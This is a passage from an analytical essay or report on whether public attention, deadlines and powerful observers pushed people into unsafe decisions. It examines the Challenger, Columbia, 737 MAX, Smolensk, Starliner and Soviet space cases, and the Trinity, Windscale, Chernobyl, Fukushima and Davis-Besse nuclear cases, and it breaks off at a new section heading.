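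### Challenger's delays

The space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after liftoff on 28 January 1986, and its seven crew members died. President Reagan appointed a commission under William Rogers, a former secretary of state, to find out why. The commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* traces the launch decision almost hour by hour, mostly in the words of the people who took part.

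NASA had planned to launch Challenger on 22 January 1986. It moved the date to the 23rd, then the 25th and then the 26th, mainly because the previous shuttle mission had flown late. On the evening of the 25th, managers called off the next day's attempt because of a bad forecast, but the weather turned out fine. On the 27th, the crew were in their seats when the ground team had trouble with a hatch handle. By the time the team had fixed it, the crosswinds at the emergency runway were too strong. Dan Rather called it another costly and embarrassing delay on the CBS Evening News.

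The flight attracted unusual attention because one of the crew was a schoolteacher, Christa McAuliffe. According to the Daily Herald, Vice President Bush announced her selection at the White House in July 1985. A week earlier, in Florida, she had watched a Challenger launch stop three seconds before liftoff because of a faulty valve. She was to teach two live lessons on the fourth day of her own flight, which would be a Friday if the shuttle launched on Tuesday 28 January. Another day's delay would have moved the lessons to a Saturday, unless NASA rearranged the schedule.

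### The teleconference

The shuttle's boosters were built in segments, and rubber O-rings sealed the joints against hot gas. The forecast for the night of the 27th was in the low twenties Fahrenheit, or about −5°C. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, feared that cold rubber would be too stiff to seal the joints in time. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, compared it to shoving a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack.

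At 8:45 that evening they presented their case by telephone to NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters. The coldest O-rings on any previous flight had been at 53°F, in January 1985, and more soot had leaked past a seal on that flight than on any other. Thiokol's head of engineering, Robert Lund, recommended waiting until the O-rings were at least 53°F, and its booster manager, Joseph Kilminster, supported him.

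George Hardy of Marshall said he was appalled by Thiokol's advice but would not launch against it. That effectively gave Thiokol a veto. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project for NASA, replied that the backup seal would hold if the first one was slow to seal. By his own account, he also objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, and that the shuttle might not fly until April under such a rule.

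Thiokol's team asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague went through the evidence again until they felt nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager present, then said they had to make a management decision and asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision. At about 11 p.m. Kilminster told NASA that Thiokol now recommended launching, and nobody on the call objected.

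Lund later told the Commission that Thiokol normally had to prove to Marshall that it was ready to fly. That night he felt he had to prove that it wasn't ready, and he couldn't, because nobody could show for certain that the joint would fail. Boisjoly remembered the meeting the same way.

Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, kept arguing with the NASA managers while his colleagues conferred. He told them he would not want to explain to a board of inquiry why he had approved a flight outside the motor's tested range. This reminder of the failure penalty did not change the outcome.

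The managers above Marshall never heard about any of this. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior, decided not to pass it on. Mulloy telephoned Arnold Aldrich, the head of the shuttle programme, at about 11:30 that night to discuss the weather facing the ships that would recover the boosters, but did not mention the O-rings. Aldrich, launch director Gene Thomas and two other senior officials testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. Thomas said that he would not have launched if he had known.

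### Whether anyone pushed for the launch

After the accident, rumours spread that the White House had wanted Challenger in orbit in time for Reagan's State of the Union address that evening. American Heritage's *Did The White House Trigger The Challenger Catastrophe?* (2024) still treats this as quite possible. The Rogers Commission questioned everyone with a key role in the decision to launch, and all of them swore that nobody outside had intervened. It found no plan to link the crew with the president's speech, and NASA did not schedule such links in the first 48 hours of a flight anyway. The Commission concluded that NASA's officials had decided to launch without any outside pressure.

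That is good evidence that the White House did not telephone. It is weaker evidence that the audience had no effect, because a manager would know without a call that another delay would be on the evening news. Nothing in the testimony about that night shows anyone at Marshall or Thiokol worrying about the press, although Amy Shira Teitel blames public pressure in her popular history of the accident.

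The Commission did find plenty of pressure inside the programme. NASA had flown nine shuttle missions in 1985 and planned fifteen for 1986, more than the Commission thought it could have managed. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported the Commission's reference to "unrelenting pressure" for more flights. Some of this pressure came from promises to customers, and some came from a deadline set by the positions of the planets, not by public attention. Two probes had to launch in May or early June 1986 or wait about a year, and NASA was preparing to launch them on a new rocket stage without safety improvements that it already planned for the military version.

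Mulloy's remark about April is consistent with this. Waiting one more day would have meant changing the launch date for the sixth time in five weeks, an embarrassing but bearable delay, but a permanent limit of 53°F would have disrupted every winter launch. In a first call that afternoon, Thiokol had suggested waiting only until noon or later the next day, which would have been much easier to accept.

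Political attention did influence other decisions. NASA added Senator Jake Garn and Representative Bill Nelson to shuttle crews at short notice. Leonard Nicholson, a manager in Houston, testified that his staff had complained about such late changes, but that the political advantages outweighed their objections. The changes took time from people preparing later flights, so political attention could have made the shuttle less safe without influencing any particular launch decision.

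The Commission found that on the night before the Challenger launch, Thiokol's managers reversed their advice at Marshall's urging "in order to accommodate a major customer". Their audience was that customer, listening by telephone. Because the customer could take its business elsewhere, the case doesn't separate the effect of being watched from the effect of the customer's power. Lund said that Hardy's reaction had made him wonder what he had missed, while Mason said that it had made little difference to him. Marshall had also raised technical points that Thiokol's engineers had not considered, so part of the change of mind may have been an honest response to those points.

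The statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley later used data from before the accident to estimate the chance of a catastrophic joint failure at about 13% at 31°F and 2% at 60°F. A manager who believed those figures and still launched would have had to think that one more delay was at least a ninth as bad as losing the shuttle and its crew. It is hard to believe that anyone thought so, and the managers more likely believed that the risk was far lower. When asked to quantify his concern, Boisjoly said he couldn't. The managers' error was therefore mostly in their estimate of the risk, not in how much risk they would accept, though pressure can distort an estimate too.

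### Diane Vaughan's account

The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years studying the same evidence for *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), and came to doubt that pressure on the night before the launch explains much. She calls a group's gradual acceptance of a fault **normalisation of deviance**. Engineers saw damaged O-rings on early flights, analysed the damage and decided it was tolerable. Each safe return made the next case easier to accept. By 1986, in her view, the managers at Marshall were following their usual rules and sincerely thought the joint was safe enough.

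The Rogers Commission's history of the joint supports much of this. According to the Commission, NASA and Thiokol first failed to recognise the problem, then failed to fix it and finally treated it as an acceptable flight risk. After a seal failed on a flight in 1985, the booster project imposed a formal restriction on further launches. Mulloy then waived it for six consecutive flights, all of which returned safely. Marshall had also stopped classing O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so it no longer appeared in the reports that would have alerted Aldrich.

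Hardy's testimony also fits Vaughan's account. While Thiokol's managers conferred, he muted his line and discussed the data with his advisers, and he said none of them disagreed about what it meant. This is about as close as the record comes to an opinion given unobserved, and it matched the one he had given on the call. However, the Commission found that at least some Marshall engineers shared Thiokol's worries, so people with doubts may have kept quiet even in that discussion.

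Vaughan's account explains Thiokol's behavior less well. Its engineers had tolerated the same damage for years and still recommended against launching. Gradual acceptance can explain why that recommendation so surprised Marshall, but not why Thiokol's managers gave way within two hours. Vaughan may be right about Marshall, and the Commission about Thiokol.

If Vaughan is right about Marshall, the launch would probably have gone ahead even without a teacher aboard or television cameras. But NASA had been promising Congress and the public a routine, economical shuttle since the 1970s, and those promises gave its engineers a reason to find the damage tolerable. Public attention could have influenced their judgment this way for years, and investigators who looked only at a single night would not detect it.

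### Columbia and a date on a screensaver

In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit its left wing. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers did not pursue the request. The shuttle broke up on its way home on 1 February, killing all seven crew members.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA had been working towards a fixed date of 19 February 2004 for launching a section of the International Space Station. The station had run far over budget, and the White House and Congress were treating the date as a test of whether NASA could keep a promise. NASA headquarters gave managers a screensaver that counted down to it. After foam hit a booster during a launch in October 2002, managers let the next shuttle fly without resolving the problem, and the deadline for analysing it fell after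 Columbia's mission.

The Board concluded that the date had influenced many decisions in the months before Columbia flew, but only that it might have subtly influenced how managers handled both foam strikes. This is closer to a finding about public visibility than anything the Rogers Commission said about outsiders, because the date mattered mainly as a public commitment to the people who paid for the station. Very few outsiders were following the foam question, so nobody would have criticised the managers for asking for pictures. Outside attention could only have made them reluctant to find a problem that would delay the station.

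### The 737 MAX and its competitor

In December 2010 Airbus announced a version of its A320 with new, more efficient engines. Boeing was still considering a new aircraft. The following July, American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for years, ordered 260 aircraft from Airbus, and Boeing decided to put new engines on its old 737 instead. Two of the resulting 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor.

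The Democratic majority of the House transportation committee reported in 2020 that strong financial pressure to compete with the new Airbus had led Boeing to cut costs and protect its schedule. Boeing had also promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training for the MAX, so it had a reason to play down anything that might require such training. In June 2018 a factory manager, Ed Pierson, recommended halting the production line because exhausted staff were making mistakes, but Boeing kept it running. His warning was not about the software, and investigators did not trace the crashes to his factory.

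This case shows the effect of competition more clearly than the effect of being watched by a rival. Boeing reacted to what Airbus was selling, and the lost orders would have hurt it just as much if Airbus had been unable to see what Boeing was doing. Nothing in the inquiry suggests that Boeing would then have designed a different aircraft.

In December 2018, between the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the Federal Aviation Administration estimated that without a fix the aircraft's flight-control software could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. A grounding would have hurt Boeing's deliveries, finances and reputation while Airbus kept selling. The public knew about the first crash but not the estimate, which came out a year later, after the second crash. Too little public visibility may have distorted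 this decision, because the regulator would have found it much harder to leave the aircraft in service if passengers had known about the estimate at the time.

### A president on board

On 10 April 2010 a Polish air force Tu-154 carrying President Lech Kaczyński crashed in fog near Smolensk in Russia, killing all 96 people on board. They were travelling to a ceremony for the Polish officers whom the Soviet secret police murdered at Katyn in 1940. The airfield had no modern landing system, and visibility was far below the permitted minimum.

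The cockpit recording is more direct evidence of an audience than most accidents leave. The captain told the foreign ministry's head of protocol, who was travelling with the president, that they probably would not be able to land. The official returned and said the president had not yet decided what to do next. The crew then attempted an approach.

Russia and Poland, which both had an interest in who was blamed, reached different conclusions about the 2010 crash of the Polish president's plane at Smolensk. The Interstate Aviation Committee, which investigated for Russia, concluded that the commander of the Polish air force had been in the cockpit and that his presence, together with the president's expected displeasure, had put psychological pressure on the crew to take an unjustified risk. The Polish government's commission found no direct pressure. It blamed poor training in the unit that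 flew the president and criticised the Russian controllers for telling the crew that they were on the correct path when they were not. Polish experts later disagreed over whether the commander's voice was on the recording at all.

They also disagreed about what the crew were trying to do. According to the Polish commission, the captain had decided to abandon the landing and pressed a button that starts an automatic climb, but this did not work because the airfield lacked the right equipment. If so, he failed to carry out a decision to stop, but the president's presence could still explain why he attempted the approach in such thick fog.

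Two other crews had faced the same choice that morning. A Polish Yak-40 carrying journalists had landed safely, though the fog was thinner then. A Russian transport aircraft had tried twice to land, then flown elsewhere. Two flights in changing weather are too small a sample to show much, but they do show that a crew without a president on board might also attempt a landing.

In August 2008, during the war in Georgia, President Kaczyński wanted to land in Tbilisi, but his pilot refused and flew to Azerbaijan instead. The president was angry and some politicians called the pilot a coward, although the defence ministry later gave him a medal. The co-pilot on that flight was later the captain at Smolensk, so he had seen that a pilot could refuse the president but might be attacked for it.

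### Starliner's return

Boeing's Starliner capsule took the astronauts Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams to the space station in June 2024. Five thrusters failed on the approach, and for a while the capsule could not move forward to dock. The visit was supposed to last one or two weeks. After eleven weeks of tests, meetings and news coverage of "stranded" astronauts, NASA announced that Starliner would return without them. They came home in March 2025 in a capsule built by SpaceX, Boeing's competitor.

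NASA's decision to return Starliner without its crew was very public. NASA made it after spending years and a great deal of money on the capsule, and after Boeing had said openly that Starliner could bring the astronauts back safely. The case suggests that public visibility does not always make people carry on with a project.

The internal debate over the capsule was heated. The Space Review's *We failed them* describes the report of an investigation team that carried out 66 interviews, in which several people remembered yelling. Some felt that they had to show the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe. Lund and Boisjoly had said the same about Challenger. Others thought that optimistic managers were lobbying for the capsule, and one compared opposing them to "pushing a rock uphill".

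The investigators traced much of this pressure to NASA's goal of having two companies able to carry astronauts, so that it would not depend on SpaceX alone. NASA accepted in February 2026 that this goal had influenced engineering and operational decisions during and after the flight, and Aerospace America reported that it had at times overridden technical concerns. The investigators also criticized the decision to launch. Thrusters had failed on both earlier uncrewed test flights, but NASA accepted the risk of more failures without solving an overheating problem. NASA now regrets the decision to launch but still defends the decision to stop, though it made both on the same mission and in front of the same audience.

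Constantly changing launch dates made things worse. In the five years before the flight, the programme spent 41 months within six months of a planned launch. According to the investigators, quoted in the SpaceQ summary, this created a stressful environment and restricted work on reducing risk. Michigan Public (2026) reported that more than 30 launch attempts had led to "cumulative schedule pressure and decision fatigue". Although the postponements were public, the investigators describe fatigue among the workforce rather than embarrassment.

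The report does not name public attention as a reason for, or an obstacle to, bringing the capsule back empty. Public attention arguably helped, because NASA would have faced an enormous failure penalty if two famous astronauts had died after weeks of televised doubts. But NASA also had advantages that Thiokol's managers lacked, including months to think and another spacecraft that could bring the crew home, so it might have made the same choice in private.

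Another thruster failed as the capsule came down, leaving only one to control movement in one direction. If that one had failed too, any crew on board would have died. Because the capsule landed safely, the precaution might still have looked unnecessary.

NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, was harsher than the report in some respects. ClickOrlando (2026) reported that he blamed NASA's initial failure to declare a serious mishap on internal pressure to keep Boeing in the programme. He had flown twice with SpaceX as a private astronaut, and he was criticising decisions made under his predecessor, Bill Nelson. But the investigators finished their report in November 2025, before Isaacman took office, so the main findings don't depend on his opinion.

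### Launches called off in public

Launch teams called off Starliner's 2024 launch twice with the astronauts strapped in, in May because of a rocket valve and in June because of a ground computer. Teams call off launches so often that public visibility probably does not always deter them. SpaceX's decision to call off a launch in front of the president in 2020 was an example of this common practice.

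The Challenger record helps explain when stopping is easy. On 27 January, NASA stopped the launch because the crosswind exceeded a firm limit. That night, weather in the booster recovery area was also outside its limit, but that limit was only advisory, and Aldrich went ahead, accepting that NASA might lose some parachutes. There was no limit for O-ring temperature, so Thiokol had to argue for one. Rogers Commission investigators also found that on the morning of the launch, managers waited an extra hour for ice on the pad to melt, in full view of the cameras.

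All of this happened within 24 hours and before the same audience. The managers stopped or waited when the danger was easy to see or measure, and went ahead when it was uncertain. A firm limit also means nobody has to take personal responsibility for the delay. The astronaut Henry Hartsfield told the Commission that without the accident, someone would soon have had to stand up and say that a launch must slip because the crew had not trained enough. That would have been the first time, which suggests that delays for this reason were harder to ask for than delays for wind.

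### Disasters in secret

The Soviet Union had terrible accidents in programmes that outsiders could not see. On 24 October 1960, engineers at the Baikonur launch site were repairing a new missile, the R-16, while it was fully fuelled. Its second stage fired on the pad and killed at least 70 people, and perhaps well over 100. The dead included Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the head of the Soviet missile forces, who had been sitting close to the missile to hurry the work along.

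The team had found faults in the missile the day before the accident that killed Nedelin. The safe course was to drain the fuel, but the missile would then have needed weeks of overhaul, and the leadership wanted a launch before the anniversary of the revolution on 7 November. The official inquiry criticised hasty decisions and overconfidence. The government falsely announced that Nedelin had died in a plane crash, and Soviet newspapers did not describe the accident until 1989.

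All three uncrewed tests of the Soyuz spacecraft had gone badly wrong before Vladimir Komarov launched on Soyuz 1 on 23 April 1967. The Soviet Union had not flown a cosmonaut for two years, while the United States had flown ten Gemini crews, and the Soviet leadership wanted a success in time for May Day. Komarov died on 24 April when the spacecraft's parachutes failed. The official inquiry concentrated on the parachutes, and most of what historians know about the political pressure comes from diaries and memoirs.

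The same programme also made a good stop decision in secret. A second Soyuz was due to launch the next day and dock with Komarov's. When one of his solar panels failed to open, officials cancelled the second launch. Engineers later found that the second spacecraft had the same parachute defect, so the decision probably saved its three cosmonauts.

Secrecy meant the public could not penalise the Soviet programme for delaying a launch, because nobody outside it would have known about the delay. It also removed much of the public penalty for failure, because the government could hide an explosion on the ground. But Nikita Khrushchev, and later Leonid Brezhnev, could still end a career over either a delay or a failure. These accidents therefore show that a deadline can become dangerous without pressure from the press or voters. Because the leaders could be a very demanding audience, the accidents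 don't show what people would do with nobody watching.

### The cases compared

| Decision | Who was watching | What stopping would have cost | Who could stop it | What investigators found about observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launching Challenger, 1986 | Press and schools; NASA, as Thiokol's customer | A short delay, or a rule that disrupted winter launches | Thiokol and NASA's managers, the most senior of whom did not know of the objections | No outside pressure, but Thiokol gave way to its customer |
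| Flying on after foam strikes, 2002–03 | White House and Congress, watching the station's schedule | A delay to the station | Shuttle managers | A fixed date may have influenced them |
| Keeping the 737 MAX in service, 2018–19 | Airlines, investors, Airbus and passengers | Lost deliveries and reputation | Boeing and the regulator | Strong commercial pressure on the programme; no separate finding on observation |
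| Approaching Smolensk, 2010 | The president and senior officials on board | A late arrival and an angry passenger | The captain | Russian investigators found pressure; Polish ones found none that was direct |
| Returning Starliner empty, 2024 | The public, Congress and SpaceX | Months more in orbit for the crew, and damage to Boeing | NASA's leaders | Pressure from an internal goal; no finding on public attention |
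| Repairing the fuelled R-16, 1960 | Khrushchev and his officials | Weeks of delay and a missed anniversary | The official commission, under Nedelin | Haste and overconfidence |
| Launching Soyuz 1, 1967 | Party leaders | A missed holiday and a longer gap behind the Americans | The official commission | Parachute failure; evidence of pressure came later |

In these cases, the influence that is easiest to trace came from people with power over the decision-maker: a customer, a president, a party leader or the politicians who funded the programme. Investigators found much less evidence that newspapers or the general public changed a decision. Distant audiences may matter less, but their influence is also harder to document, because a manager's private worry about news coverage leaves less of a record than a customer's remark on the telephone.

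Six of the seven decisions were followed by deaths, and all six involved a deadline or a powerful observer. Because the cases were selected for their outcomes, this pattern is weak evidence of how much either factor raised the risk.

The shuttle program offers one comparison with a less public launch. The January 1985 flight that leaked so much soot was a military mission. The Air Force kept its cargo secret and withheld the exact launch time until nine minutes before liftoff. NASA delayed that flight by a day because of freezing weather. A year later, with a teacher on board and several delays already in the news, NASA launched Challenger on a colder morning. This is consistent with publicity making people reluctant to stop. But the concern in 1985 was ice rather than the O-rings, reporters were waiting at the launch site both times, and by 1986 managers had seen shuttles return safely with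 damaged seals for another year. Two launches are too few to show which differences mattered.

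## Nuclear programmes, secret and public

Governments and companies have tested bombs and run reactors both in secrecy and in front of regulators, reporters and protesters. The physical dangers were similar, so nuclear history allows a broader comparison than two shuttle launches. The comparison is still rough, because a country at war accepts risks that an electricity company would not, and because powerful leaders have often demanded quick results from secret programmes, as they did with the Soviet space launches.

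### Trinity and the Potsdam conference

On 16 July 1945 the United States tested the first nuclear bomb in the New Mexico desert. The test, code-named Trinity, needed good weather. According to Atomic Archive's *Los Alamos*, a history of the laboratory that built the bomb, rain could have damaged the electrical circuits or washed concentrated fallout (radioactive dust) onto a small area after the explosion. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb programme, said a physicist had first raised fallout as a possible problem only six months earlier.

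The wind direction also had to be right to within a few degrees, so that the cloud would miss any town too large to evacuate. Isegoria, in *At no time was there any idea of testing the gun-type bomb*, reprints an account in which Groves recalls worrying most about Amarillo, about 300 miles away.

CNM's *Testing the Bomb* recounts that in June the chief meteorologist, Jack Hubbard, forecast the best weather for 18–21 July and the second best for 12–14 July. The team wasn't ready in time for the earlier period and fired the bomb between the two. In *Final Preparations for Rehearsals and Test*, the test director, Bainbridge, recalls that on 30 June each division head gave the earliest date they could finish the work, and the planners moved the test from 13 to 16 July.

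The team did not wait for the later period because President Truman was about to meet the British and Soviet leaders at Potsdam, in Germany, and needed the result as soon as possible. Groves was extremely anxious to keep to the schedule, partly because he knew a successful test would affect the ultimatum the Allies would issue from there.

According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Countdown at Trinity*, two hours before the planned time it was still raining, the winds were unfavourable and Hubbard could not promise that the weather would clear before dawn. The arming party stayed at the foot of the bomb's tower until Hubbard's weather report came by telephone just before 5 a.m. *The Test*, Groves's report to the Secretary of War, puts the explosion at 5.30. The team therefore waited for better weather, but only for a few hours.

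Truman could use the result of the Trinity test at Potsdam, so delaying the test would have been a disadvantage even if nobody had thought less of Groves for it. That disadvantage is not a stopping penalty. But Truman was also Groves's commander-in-chief, and we cannot tell from these accounts how much Groves wanted to give him useful information and how much he wanted to please him.

Secrecy also meant that the people living downwind, who had most reason to prefer a delay, did not know about the test and could not ask the army to wait until 18 July. The explosion was hard to hide. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* quotes a coded cable to Secretary of War Henry Stimson that described the test as a surgical operation and called a local press release necessary because interest extended a great distance.

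### Windscale

At Windscale, on the coast of north-west England, two reactors made plutonium for British bombs. In October 1957 the core of one caught fire and released radioactive material over two days.

The programme had been in a hurry for years. Lowry (2017) describes how, as the reactors were starting up in 1950, managers found that one would work better with less metal in its core, so they decided to trim the fins of the fuel cartridges. Staff did this on site because the timetable left no time to send the cartridges back to the factory. After the United States tested a hydrogen bomb in March 1954, the government wanted one too, which required tritium, a form of hydrogen. Sun argues that the resulting pressure on Windscale, which was designed only to make plutonium, led to the near disaster.

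That may be right, but nobody knows exactly how the fire began. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the official historian, Lorna Arnold, thought the cause may have been the failure of either one of the 70,000 uranium cartridges or one of the cartridges for making tritium. The hurry to build a hydrogen bomb contributed directly if a tritium cartridge failed, but the fire might have happened without that hurry if it was a uranium cartridge. In either case the pressure came from a government that wanted weapons, and the staff would have felt it without any press coverage.

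Concern about publicity is much better documented after the fire than before it. The prime minister, Harold Macmillan, was about to revive the nuclear partnership that the Americans had ended in 1946. According to Times Higher Education's *No stranger to fall-out*, he feared that the accident would help the partnership's American opponents. A committee under William Penney, who led the weapons programme, interviewed 37 people and examined 73 exhibits within nine days, according to the abstract of its *Report on the accident at Windscale No. 1 Pile*.

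On 8 November Macmillan told Parliament he was anxious to provide "the fullest possible information", then presented a less technical version of Penney's report (Hansard, 1957). According to Learning on Screen's *Windscale accident papers released* (1988), government papers released thirty years later showed that he had ordered the rewrite after warnings that the original would damage public confidence in nuclear power.

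Fear of publicity affected what the government told people after the fire, but these accounts show no sign that it affected how the staff ran the reactor or fought the fire. A softened public account could still make later decisions less safe, because outside engineers could not look for similar faults elsewhere if that was all they had.

### Chernobyl

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, was due to shut down for maintenance on 25 April 1986. Its managers planned a safety test just beforehand. According to Nuclear Engineering International, they wanted to know whether a turbine slowing down after losing its steam could briefly keep the cooling pumps running during a power cut.

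The most authoritative account of the disaster is *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), in which advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency revised their earlier report. The reactor exploded during a test. The 1992 report reprints the findings of a Soviet commission, which said the plant should have done this test before the reactor entered service in December 1983. Engineers had tried versions of it in 1982, 1984 and 1985.

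By 2 p.m. on 25 April, operators had reduced the reactor to half power and disconnected its emergency cooling system for the test. The Kiev grid controller then asked them to postpone the test. The reactor supplied electricity for about nine more hours, still without emergency cooling, before the operators resumed reducing power at 11.10 p.m.

Running at reduced power had allowed xenon, a gas that slows the nuclear reaction, to build up in the core. At 12.28 a.m. the power fell almost to zero. The operators had planned to run the test at 700 megawatts of heat or more, but they could only get the power back to 200, and only by withdrawing nearly all the control rods. They changed the test plan on the spot and went ahead. The test began at 1.23 a.m., and 36 seconds later somebody pressed the emergency shutdown button. Because of a design fault, the rods going in briefly strengthened the reaction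 in the lower part of the core. The IAEA's advisers think this was probably decisive, although they are not certain what started the surge in power.

The operators were under pressure because the grid needed electricity and the test was more than two years late, neither of which had anything to do with the press or voters. Abandoning the test would probably have meant waiting for another maintenance shutdown, which seems a minor setback, since the reactor was about to shut down anyway. The operators may have carried on mainly because they did not know how dangerous the reactor had become. They thought the minimum number of inserted rods was there to keep the power evenly spread, and did not realise that the reactor became unstable with fewer rods inserted.

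Staff at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania had discovered the fault in the rods in 1983. The chief designer informed the other plants and promised changes, but did not make them. Chernobyl's operators also did not know what had caused a 1975 accident at a reactor of the same type near Leningrad. According to the IAEA's advisers, the Soviet regulator was not independent and could not resist pressure for production.

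The first international account of the accident was misleading because the Soviet government controlled the information. In August 1986 Soviet experts told a meeting in Vienna that the operators had broken several rules, and the IAEA's advisers found this plausible. The experts did not mention the fault in the rods. Yet V. P. Volkov, of the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow, had written to the country's leaders on 9 May blaming the reactor's design. There were several theories at the time, so the leaders may not have known that Volkov was right, but the foreign experts never had the chance to consider his.

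Even a partial release of data helped. Western analysts could not easily reproduce the surge in power from the Vienna figures, so they looked for another cause and suggested the control rods. Soviet experts acknowledged the rods' effect in 1987. Two Soviet reports in 1991 then presented what *Three Decades after Chernobyl* calls a completely different picture of the accident, and the IAEA's advisers shifted much of the blame from the operators to the reactor's design. The advisers still criticised the operators for changing the test instead of stopping it.

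Secrecy also left people living nearby in danger. IChemE recounts that nobody alerted or evacuated a town one mile away while the fires burned.

### When an improvement looks like a confession

A public audience can make a nuclear plant less safe too. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused several meltdowns at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan. Nineteen months later the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), admitted for the first time that it could have taken precautions, CBS News reported.

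A presentation by an internal TEPCO task force gives unusually direct evidence of a company's fear of public reaction (TEPCO, 2012). The task force admitted that the company had feared having to shut the plant down at once if it disclosed its studies of tsunami risk. The company had also worried that new measures against severe accidents would alarm local people, strengthen the anti-nuclear movement and expose it to lawsuits. It had added no more measures after completing one set in 2002.

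In a second presentation that December, TEPCO (2012) recalled that it had assured the government in its 1966 application to build the plant that the safety systems would work reliably. A company that has made such a promise cannot easily announce a safety improvement, because people will ask why it is necessary.

Suppose people living near a plant think there is a 10% chance that it is unsafe. They believe that owners build a higher sea wall at nine in ten unsafe plants but at only one in ten safe ones. If their plant's owner builds one, they should raise their estimate to 50%. If all owners had to build the same wall, their estimate should stay at 10%.

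Now suppose the wall costs 4 and prevents expected losses of 10, so the owner should build it. But if building it also creates a 5% chance of a forced shutdown that would cost the owner 200, the expected cost rises to 14, and the owner is better off not building it.

In the reputation models, stopping carries a penalty because continuing makes a manager look able. TEPCO's managers were instead afraid that the public would learn something true about the plant. The company had a trial calculation of a tsunami 15.7 metres high, when its working estimate was 5.7 metres. If outsiders had seen that calculation and demanded a shutdown until the plant was better protected, they might well have been right. It was harmful that outsiders would notice a new wall but could not see the studies behind it. If they had seen the studies all along, leaving the plant unprotected would have embarrassed the managers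 more than building the wall.

TEPCO's admission is credible because it could hurt the company in court. But fear of how outsiders would react was only part of the explanation. The October presentation lists eleven underlying reasons for the poor tsunami estimates and the missing precautions, and four of them concern lawsuits, public alarm or a forced shutdown. The others include complacency, poor communication between departments and too much paperwork. Claims Journal (2012) reported that in December the task force said TEPCO had not expected a disaster beyond its assumptions. If the company sincerely thought the danger was negligible, it might have taken no precautions even in private. However, its managers also had a reason not to look too closely at evidence that would have obliged them to act.

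### Davis-Besse

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) works much more openly than the Soviet regulator did, but it too let a reactor keep running after its staff had drafted an order to shut it down.

In early 2001, inspectors at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found cracks running around some of the metal tubes, or nozzles, that pass through the lid of a reactor. If such a crack went all the way round, pressure could blow the nozzle out and the reactor could lose its cooling water. In August the NRC wrote to the operators of all 69 American reactors of this general type. It proposed that operators of the twelve reactors most likely to have cracks complete inspections by 31 December or explain why it was safe to wait. By late November only FirstEnergy, the owner of Davis-Besse in Ohio, had not reached an agreement with the NRC. Inspections had found cracked nozzles or welds at all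 six reactors of similar design, but FirstEnergy wanted to delay its inspection until a refuelling shutdown planned for 30 March 2002.

*NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse* (2002), by the agency's internal watchdog, the inspector general, describes what happened next. On 21 November the NRC's staff sent the commissioners a draft order to shut the plant. A week later, FirstEnergy offered to shut down on 16 February, run the reactor slightly cooler until then and take other precautions. After a public meeting with the company, 12 to 16 NRC staff met privately and voted. Three still wanted to issue the order. In a second vote, everyone agreed that an accident was not likely before 16 February. The NRC accepted the offer.

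When the reactor stopped, inspectors found cracks in five of its 69 nozzles, within the range the staff had predicted. They then found a hole about the size of a pineapple, which nobody had predicted. Leaking acid had eaten through the six-inch steel lid, leaving less than a centimetre of stainless steel lining. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, says that the lining had not been designed to hold back the pressure and had begun to bulge and crack.

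The inspector general concluded that the delay stemmed "in large part" from a desire to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. He also found that staff had wanted absolute proof of a problem before ordering a shutdown, although the law required only that they lack reasonable assurance the plant was safe. Thiokol's engineers had faced a similar demand for proof the night before Challenger flew. The staff had also chosen a date for convenience, which made their position harder to defend. When commissioners' assistants asked why the reactor would be safe on 31 December but unsafe a few days later, nobody had a good answer.

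Some staff did think about appearances. One manager said that a shutdown order would weaken outside confidence in the industry's ability to make the right decisions. An engineer said that it would give the operator a "black eye" and bad local press. But the inspector general did not blame publicity in any of the five findings, and these remarks don't show that anyone voted to avoid those effects. FirstEnergy's president had also told the NRC that a telephone call would be enough for him to shut the plant before the end of the year. The regulator could therefore have stopped the reactor without the embarrassment of a formal order, though a shutdown would still have cost money.

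The NRC's commissioners rejected most of the criticism. In *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*, their chairman, Meserve (2003), replied that the staff had put safety first, that the letter to operators had always allowed for later inspections, and that it was unfair to judge the decision by a hole that nobody knew about. He said the draft order was a precaution in case talks failed. A member of the inspector general's office told ENR that the office's report had never accused staff of sacrificing public safety.

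Meserve was right about hindsight. The hole had probably been growing for years. If it took four years, the 47-day delay was about 3% of that time, although the danger per day was greatest at the end. But GAO's criticism would hold even if there had been no hole. The NRC had no guidance for deciding whether to shut a plant, did not explain its decision in writing for a year, and used a risk estimate that was too low but still exceeded the risk it normally accepts.

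The NRC had missed a better chance to stop the reactor two years earlier. According to GAO, NRC inspectors saw acid deposits on the lid and clogged air monitors but did not recognise how serious these signs were. The inspector general's memorandum, *Agency Response to the Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry* (Bell, 2004), calls the agency's work during the plant's April 2000 shutdown an institutional failure. The agency mostly failed to understand the evidence, and fear of public scrutiny does not explain that failure.

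### Shutting reactors after Fukushima

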